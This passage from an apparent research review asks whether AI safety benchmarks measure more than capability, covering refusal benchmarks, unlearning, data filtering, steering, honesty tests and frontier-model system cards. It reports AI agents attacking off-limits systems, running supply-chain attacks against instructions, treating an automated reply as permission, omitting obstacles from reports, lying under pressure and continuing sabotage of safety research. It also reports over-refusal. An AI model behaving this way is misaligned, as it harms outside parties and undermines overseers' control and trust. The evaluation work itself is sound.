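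*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports even less agreement. The researchers tested 12 recent models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (another injection benchmark) and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents break rules to meet performance targets. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They reported a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results and concluded that the rankings were essentially unrelated.

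Two of the four benchmarks make this conclusion doubtful. On InjecAgent, 10 of those 11 models were never fooled, so the test can barely rank them. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst scores. They followed the planted instructions in almost all of the 250 cases, but in none of the 50 cases on InjecAgent, which tests the same type of attack.

The researchers' explanation is that highly capable agents follow every instruction they meet, including planted ones. This is hard to reconcile with the InjecAgent results, or with the competition in which no more than 8.5% of attacks succeeded against any model. The AgentDojo scores may instead be reversed, as one version of the MACHIAVELLI scores probably was in 2024. Corrected for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56 and makes Grok 4.20 the least safe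 of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. A W that high would arise by chance only about one time in 70. It isn't possible to tell which direction is right without the underlying records, so the study is weak evidence that agent-safety tests disagree.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The largest of these panels covers ordinary chat rather than agents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 usable questions. They used item response theory to estimate each model's "ability" on each benchmark, meaning its tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question.

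| Benchmark | What a high score means | How answers are marked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | By a language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | By a language model trained for the purpose | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles of writing | By a language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | By a language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
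| TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | By similarity to model answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | By a classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | By matching text | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Responding safely to health questions | By matching text | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.32, four times the usual limit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

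The first factor, refusal strictness, ranges from models that refuse readily to models that answer readily. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks are nearly interchangeable. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes needless refusal (over-refusal). So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

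The truthfulness factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Its name does not fully describe it, because one of its two benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors based on the pattern of results, and they caution that the factors are not necessarily validated concepts.

The third factor, contextual harm, has the weakest support. It correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness, and one form of parallel analysis supported three factors while another supported only two. A separate analysis of the individual questions also supported two factors by one standard criterion. The contextual harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because its two benchmarks are the only ones in the set scored by automated text matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard the existence of at least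 two factors as the robust result.

#### What the factors imply about capability

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not compare any of the three factors with capability, so their study cannot show directly whether one of them simply measures capability. But the correlations between the benchmarks narrow the possibilities somewhat.

Suppose that HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores, with higher being better on both, correlate at −0.7, and that a capability score correlates at c with each. The sum of the two standardised safety scores has a variance of 2 − 1.4, or 0.6, and the capability score correlates with that sum at 2c/√0.6. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, c can be at most about 0.39. Capability could therefore have a strong positive correlation with one of these benchmarks but not with both, so making a model more capable will not automatically improve its results on both.

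A similar limit applies to truthfulness and refusal strictness, the two factors that are almost unrelated to each other. If their correlation is zero, the squares of their correlations with capability can add up to at most 1. The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with capability in 2024. If the truthfulness factor correlated as strongly, the correlation between refusal strictness and capability could be no stronger than 0.59, whether positive or negative. The weak correlations between jailbreak results and capability in 2024 are well within that limit. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used written answers to TruthfulQA, and the choice of format made a large difference in 2024, so 0.81 may not apply to their truthfulness factor.

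### What happens when scores are averaged

A single average of safety benchmarks combines conflicting behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A hypothetical model that refuses everything would score 100 on HarmBench, 100 on SORRY-Bench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67. Another that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones would average 65. The first model is useless but has the higher average because two of the three benchmarks reward refusal.

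The full set of eight tests has the same imbalance, since five reward refusing harmful requests and one penalises needless refusal. If a model refused ten percentage points more requests of every kind, and its other two scores stayed the same, its average would rise by five points.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how strongly the benchmarks in such averages correlate with one another. The three refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.18, which becomes 0.78 if OR-Bench-Hard's scores are reversed. Reversing them also makes the average of all eight benchmarks easier to estimate from a small sample. With 25 randomly chosen questions, the correlation between the estimated and the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

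The reversed average is more coherent, but it would make a poor safety score because it measures how strictly a model refuses and rises when the model turns down harmless requests. Whichever direction is chosen, a single number can reward both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones only if someone decides how much each is worth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report separate scores where benchmarks diverge and justify the weights in any average.

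A developer can also move a model along the strictness scale without retraining it. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale. If a typical question has a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to about 84%.

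### Needless refusal in agent tests

Some agent-safety scores reward excessive caution in the same way. R-Judge, which tests how well models judge agents' records, uses F1 as its main score. F1 combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. *Safety, or Just Capability?* used a version of R-Judge in which 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

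The same R-Judge answers can also yield either a strong or a negligible correlation with capability, depending on the score used. Among 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records and so gives a program that labels every record unsafe only 0.5, correlated at 0.71. The share of harmless records correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16.

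AgentHarm has a related problem. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models tested, had the highest safety score, 0.89. Its score may be high partly because it was unable to complete harmful tasks that it attempted.

To check whether models did well on AgentHarm simply by refusing everything, the researchers ran XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Claude-3-Haiku refused 60% of these, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. After controlling for capability, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and refusing harmless requests was −0.01. This is evidence against blanket refusal as the explanation, but with 17 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.5.

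Most agent-safety benchmarks don't measure usefulness, so they would not show whether a safer agent is also less useful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classifies 40 of them: 24 report only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine the two in one score, and one explicitly measures over-refusal.

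## Experiments that change safety while capability stays fixed

A correlation between safety and capability scores across released models cannot show whether a safety test measures capability or only shares a cause with it, such as training compute. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by changing one model's training or internal workings and testing it with and without the change. Both versions have the same developer and size, so those factors cannot explain a difference in scores. If the change moves the safety score but not the capability scores, the two are separable, however strongly they correlate across released models.

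These results depend on how capability is checked. A treatment can damage skills that the check doesn't cover, and a short test can be too noisy to detect a small loss.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

Hazardous knowledge is a demanding case for this kind of experiment, because accuracy on WMDP had a correlation of 88.6% with the capabilities score among the 2024 chat models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the questions together with an unlearning method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). The method changes a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads a text. It works as follows:

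1. Tell the model that it is a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism, then that it is an expert, and record the activations each time. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction that represents lack of knowledge.
2. Train the model on hazardous texts so that its activations move in that direction.
3. During the same training, penalise any change in the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text.

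Training minimises L = L(forget) + α × L(retain). L(forget) measures how far the activations on hazardous texts are from the novice-like target, L(retain) measures how much the activations on ordinary text have changed, and α sets the balance between them. The training texts include papers that the question writers used, but not the questions themselves.

Li and colleagues applied CUT to two open chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They also applied three older unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP and MMLU. MT-Bench rates conversation quality.

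| Model and treatment | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| with SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, untreated | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

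CUT removed 89% of Zephyr's advantage over guessing on the WMDP biology questions but only 4% of its advantage on MMLU. LLMU removed 15% of the advantage on biology and 40% on MMLU. A lower WMDP score can therefore come from targeted forgetting or from general damage, and the MMLU score is needed to distinguish the two.

The two untreated models give a rough estimate of how much WMDP scores would fall if they followed capability. Yi scored 14.4 points higher than Zephyr on MMLU and 10.8 points higher on WMDP biology, or about 0.75 points of biology per point of MMLU. CUT lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 1.5 points, so on that trend its biology score should have fallen by about one point, but it fell by 36. Two models can't establish a precise trend, but the difference between one point and 36 is too large for that imprecision to matter.

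Some of the damage is not visible in average MMLU scores. Zephyr's scores held steady in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary Wikipedia text gives the method little information about which biological knowledge to keep. In this experiment, hazardous knowledge could be separated from general capability, but much less easily from legitimate knowledge of the same subjects.

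Li and colleagues also tested both models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so unlearning did more than suppress answers to the published test. Researchers still use this design. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, describes WMDP and MMLU accuracy as the paired measures for testing unlearning on Zephyr-7B.

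### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant texts before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Because the models had equal parameter counts and training compute, neither can explain a difference in the results.

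The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms from biology. The strict version removes any document with at least two of these terms, which excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The looser version works the same way in that stage, but in the final stage, which covers 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, it passes flagged documents to a small classifier that can approve them.

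O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix a flaw in WMDP's biology questions, many of which can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without the question text. The researchers removed those 405 from their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they did not present the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable one as its answer.

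| Test (%) | No filter | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still contain clues. The general scores hardly changed, except that the LAMBADA score rose with the looser filter. The paper elsewhere reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model, so the gain probably didn't come from filtering, and differences of a few points on one test mean little.

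Filtering might have removed practice with multiple-choice questions as well as biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the loosely filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the WMDP test, the unfiltered model reaching 45.6% and the filtered one 35.8%, so the gap of roughly ten points remained. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore does not explain the result, though it can distort comparisons between released models.

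These experiments also help explain the strong correlation in the 2024 panel. More training compute increases a model's hazardous knowledge when the training data contain it, and broad collections of web text usually contain some. When the researchers removed the texts containing it, models trained with the same compute had nearly the same general scores but much less hazardous knowledge.

Filtering may not work as well for a model's propensities. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models from another research group, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The two models had similar general scores. The filtered model was only slightly harder to turn harmful through further training, and it was easier to jailbreak by putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from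 a few documents, whereas a model can be toxic or try to help with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. Because the models were small, this remains a hypothesis for larger ones.

### Narrow training that spoils conduct elsewhere

Training can also make behaviour worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it give misaligned answers to a broad range of unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is much stronger on some questions than on others.

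They tried different training schedules for one narrow task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The unevenness seems to depend partly on the model before fine-tuning, since its activations on the test questions could be used to predict the detailed alignment scores afterwards. The narrow training also shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, which may be how the effect spreads.

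Emergent misalignment shows that safety and capability are separable only if the model stays capable after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a model generally incoherent, its safety score may fall along with its capability because a judge may mark incoherent answers as misaligned. The alignment scores and activation shifts that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe cannot rule this out by themselves. Ruling it out requires general test scores from before and after the fine-tuning, and ideally from a control model trained on harmless examples of the same narrow task.

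### The safety tax

Some safety training does lower capability. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied two stages of training in large reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The first stage, reasoning training, improved reasoning but made the models less safe. Safety training then restored safety but reduced reasoning ability.

How much capability a model loses in safety training can depend on the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its capability more. The survey describes similar losses in earlier chat models, where training on human preferences reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

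*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training (J₀) to after it (J₁), or zero if performance does not drop. A model that falls from 70% to 66% on a reasoning test has a tax of four percentage points.

This definition leaves open whether safety training causes a loss, whereas the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows. The definition also counts any measured drop, including one due to chance. Suppose that on 40 of 200 questions, only one of the two versions, before or after safety training, answers correctly. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about (√40)/200, or 3.2 points, so a four-point tax on this test would be weak evidence of a real loss.

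Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists methods such as training on better examples of reasoning about safety and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning give a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* aims to raise safety without reducing general capability by selecting training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that software can verify. The 2025 survey concluded that methods up to then had reduced the loss to a slight one.

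Safety training raised safety scores but lowered reasoning scores, whereas both would have risen if safety scores measured capability. The safety tax is therefore a practical difficulty in improving safety with these methods, which harmed reasoning at least somewhat. The difficulty does not apply to every safety intervention, since filtering data in *Deep Ignorance* did not clearly lower scores on general tests. However, that filtering removed knowledge, while safety training for reasoning models changes how they respond.

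### Steering one safety property and moving others

Capability may stay fixed while other safety properties change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SteeringSafety* using representation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and often needs no further training. Researchers compare activations on contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, to find a direction associated with a behaviour, then add that direction to the activations or remove it.

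The main experiments applied five steering methods to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers tried to suppress refusal and to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the supplied text and making unsupported claims) and two kinds of bias. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets, including reasoning tests.

Two measures summarise the results. Effectiveness is the improvement on the target as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in all the other scores. If four other scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Because squaring removes the signs, a beneficial side effect counts as much as a harmful one of the same size.

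Suppressing refusal worked best. Two methods, DIM and ACE, had an effectiveness above 50% on Llama and Qwen, meaning the steered models complied with more than half of the harmful requests, up from less than 5%. The effectiveness of bias steering never reached 20%, possibly because the models already scored well. Hallucination steering worked on only some models.

Steering any of the properties produced less than 2% entanglement with reasoning. Entanglement with social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring certain brands, and with moral and political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. The largest single drop in a social behaviour score was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more biased and worse at judging everyday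 moral situations, but had negligible effects of this kind on Qwen.

The reasoning scores stayed stable partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Separability requires only that some settings change safety and leave reasoning alone, so the filter doesn't undermine the case for it. But GPQA, one of the reasoning tests, is very hard for models this small, and scores near the guessing level have little room to fall.

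Changing one safety property in a model can therefore change another, even if the two are barely correlated across a panel of models. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated across the 134 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, yet suppressing refusal inside one model affected nearly every other safety property that Siu and colleagues measured. Siu and colleagues suggest that models may store several features in overlapping sets of activations, so that steering one also changes others, but they have not tested this. They also did not try to increase refusal, because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything.

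### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Researchers can also try to remove capability from the measurement, as with RMS calibration error. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) takes this approach to honesty. A truthfulness test marks a false answer wrong whether the model is mistaken or lying. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to lie.

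The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of them held back from publication. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test runs as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false.
2. Separately, the model answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions. Inconsistent answers count as having no belief.
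3. Another language model converts each answer into a definite position on the proposition, or records that there is none.
4. Software compares these positions. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts is inaccurate.

A model is inaccurate but honest if it wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5% and says so under pressure. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and examples where it has no belief do not lower the score.

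*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. Some ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it invents statistics or repeats a falsehood it told earlier. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues list exact lying rates for ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, lying in 26.6% of examples, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o and 63.0% for Grok 2, the highest.

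Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy on MASK and −59.9% with honesty. The 95% intervals are roughly 74% to 94% and −80% to −28%, assuming the models are independent. Although MASK defines accuracy and honesty as separate properties, models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate and to lie more often.

The scoring may account for some of the negative correlation. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, and a model can lie only about propositions it has a belief about. Suppose two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs, but one has a belief on 60% of the examples and the other on 90%. They lie on 24% and 36% of the examples, so their honesty scores are 76% and 64%, although they are equally honest about what they believe. Dividing lies by the number of examples on which the model has a belief would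 remove this difference.

The ability to follow instructions could also affect the score. Many pressure prompts in effect ask for a falsehood, and a stronger model may be better at producing one. A weak model that misunderstands the task may avoid lying by accident, just as weak base models resisted jailbreaks in 2024 because their answers were muddled.

Some evidence suggests that MASK detects lying. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. Manual and automatic labels agreed on 86.4% of 150 examples from all the models. Models that placed more value on honest actions in a separate set of choices also lied less often, with a correlation of −51.9% when examples without a belief are included. This correlation is evidence of convergent validity, which few safety benchmarks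 have.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also ran two interventions on Llama-2 models. A system prompt asking for honest answers raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. A method that trains the model's internal activations towards honest responses raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. They report only the honesty gains, so the second method could also have changed capability. The system prompt adds no knowledge and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its effect is hard to attribute to greater capability.

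### From the laboratory to released models

A treatment matters for a released model only if it lasts. Li and colleagues tried to recover hazardous answers from Yi-34B using automatically optimised text. The attack worked on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still gave gibberish after 2,500. But they tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. O'Brien and colleagues report that others have undone safeguards of this general type with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

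In their own comparison, training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous material. The filtered models still had little hazardous knowledge after the same training, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so a separation between safety and capability that disappears after light training offers little protection in open models.

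Even the filtered models could use hazardous information when the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when further training was paired with relevant text in the prompt. The WMDP score measures what a model knows without help, and an agent that can search the web may not need that knowledge.

These results may also not hold for larger models. The largest model in these unlearning and filtering experiments had 34 billion parameters. The filtered models had no formal instruction tuning and scored lower on WMDP than comparable open models. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. O'Brien and colleagues recommend studying how the effect of filtering changes with scale.

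Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to training compute. The loss of useful knowledge may be a greater obstacle than compute, because virologists and security specialists need much of what these methods remove. Li and colleagues propose that developers give the public an unlearned model and keep the full one for approved users.

The correlation across a panel of models also depends on how widely developers adopt such treatments. Suppose models average 65% on WMDP's biology questions, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.886 with capability. If developers unlearned this knowledge in half of the models, chosen without regard to capability, and those models all fell to 25%, the correlation across the panel would drop to about 0.24, even though no model's general capability had changed. The strong correlation in 2024 came from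 models whose developers had mostly left hazardous knowledge in, and it will persist in later panels if developers continue to do so.

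## Safety results for frontier models as capability rises

Most of the panels described so far consist of open or older models. Evidence on the strongest systems of 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) and from government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

These sources usually compare a new model with one or two predecessors, which is too few to estimate a correlation. With two models, a rank correlation can only be +1 or −1. With three, two unrelated tests rank the models in the same order one time in six. Such comparisons can still disprove a general rule by providing a single well-measured exception.

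### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is clearly more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run of an AISI test, while Sol failed every time.

The first eight rows of the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the eighth is a test by the research organisation Apollo Research. The last row is an AISI result reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figures are percentages of runs or tasks, and lower is safer.

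| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5 | 0 |
| Warnings | Looking for a way past an access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Planted target | Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard cyber task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52 | 0 |
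| Office work | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Office work with a confirmation policy | The same | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Simulated coding work | Conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Welfare research | Falsifying data labels | 36 | 0.17 |
| Supply-chain attack | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3 | 29.2 |

Astra did better on the first eight tests, and chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest difference. In the simulated coding work, which consisted of 54,218 tasks taken from OpenAI employees' past use, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

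The planted-target result is especially informative because Astra captured the legitimate target in only 1.3% of runs but never attacked the off-limits one. An easy legitimate task therefore does not explain the lack of attacks. OpenAI built this test after a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's failure rate as 48%, whereas the 55.4% in the system card is for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

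OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' panel, models that handled harmful requests more safely tended to refuse more harmless ones, but Astra's results suggest that developers can improve both at once.

Some of OpenAI's other tests favour the newer model by design, so safety scores can improve between generations even if safety does not. The prompts in its fixed jailbreak test were written by attacker models that OpenAI instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects those earlier models to score lower. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of prompts, but not all the same ones. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0%, while the newer one scores higher because it passes some of those prompts.

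#### Four models are still too few

The office-work test also included two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, gives a rough measure of capability for all four models.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Harmful outcomes (%) | With confirmation policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
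| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The Spearman correlation between capability and safety is 0.8 without the confirmation policy and 0.4 with it. With only four models, two unrelated measures would reach 0.8 by chance one time in six. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the one with the highest clinical score caused the most harm under the policy.

The policy is a set of instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. Without changing the model, it cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by 10.8 points, about 70% of the gap between Sol and Astra without the policy. An agent's safety score therefore depends heavily on the instructions it is given.

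### An attack that the stronger model completed more often

A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. In AISI's supply-chain test, a model works on a difficult cybersecurity problem after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Language models simulate the outside world, so the attacks reach no real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity.

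Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 completed none, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests. AISI's summary of the results also describes unsanctioned attack activity as more frequent in Astra than in previous OpenAI models.

The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count in the system card fell to 2 of 500. Unclear instructions therefore explain much but not all of the behaviour, because Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

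Astra was also the only one of the three models that asked for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after recognising that the reply was automated. Astra ranks as the least safe of the three when the score counts completed attacks, but it would rank as the safest if the score counted requests for permission instead.

A count of completed attacks also mixes propensity with capability. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the other in 95%. They would complete attacks in 6% and 28.5% of runs, close to the observed gap, despite being equally inclined to attack. AISI found that Astra engaged more often in a range of attack activities, not only completed attacks, so capability is probably not the whole explanation.

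AISI based the simulation on real cases, one of which occurred during its own testing. AISI ran the same cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two. These counts depend partly on how many runs each model had.

### The two Astra models that followed

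OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model completed complex tasks better than GPT-6 Astra but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It was also less reliable in telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there is a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment". Neither report gives test scores, so the size of the decline is unclear.

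The trade-off Jain described to reporters concerns persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which would help it on capability tests that reward completed work. But persistence can also lead an agent to continue without permission or use unsafe outside services. Capability and restraint can still improve together, as GPT-6 Astra had improved on both capability and most tests of restraint.

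Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. Its capability scores rose again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. In AISI's simulated network, the median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

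The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. The new model was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, and therefore regards similar scores as falling behind.

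Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also affects later research, because outside researchers usually study released models. If developers hold back capable models that fail alignment tests, these researchers' samples will contain too few models that are both capable and unsafe. This would raise the measured correlation between capability and safety even if making models more capable did not make them safer.

### Mixed results for Claude models

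Different tests of one model can also give conflicting results. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, as its best-aligned release to date "by a significant margin", according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card. But in AISI's tests of whether models would continue sabotage of AI safety research that was already under way, it actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% and 4% for two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 0%.

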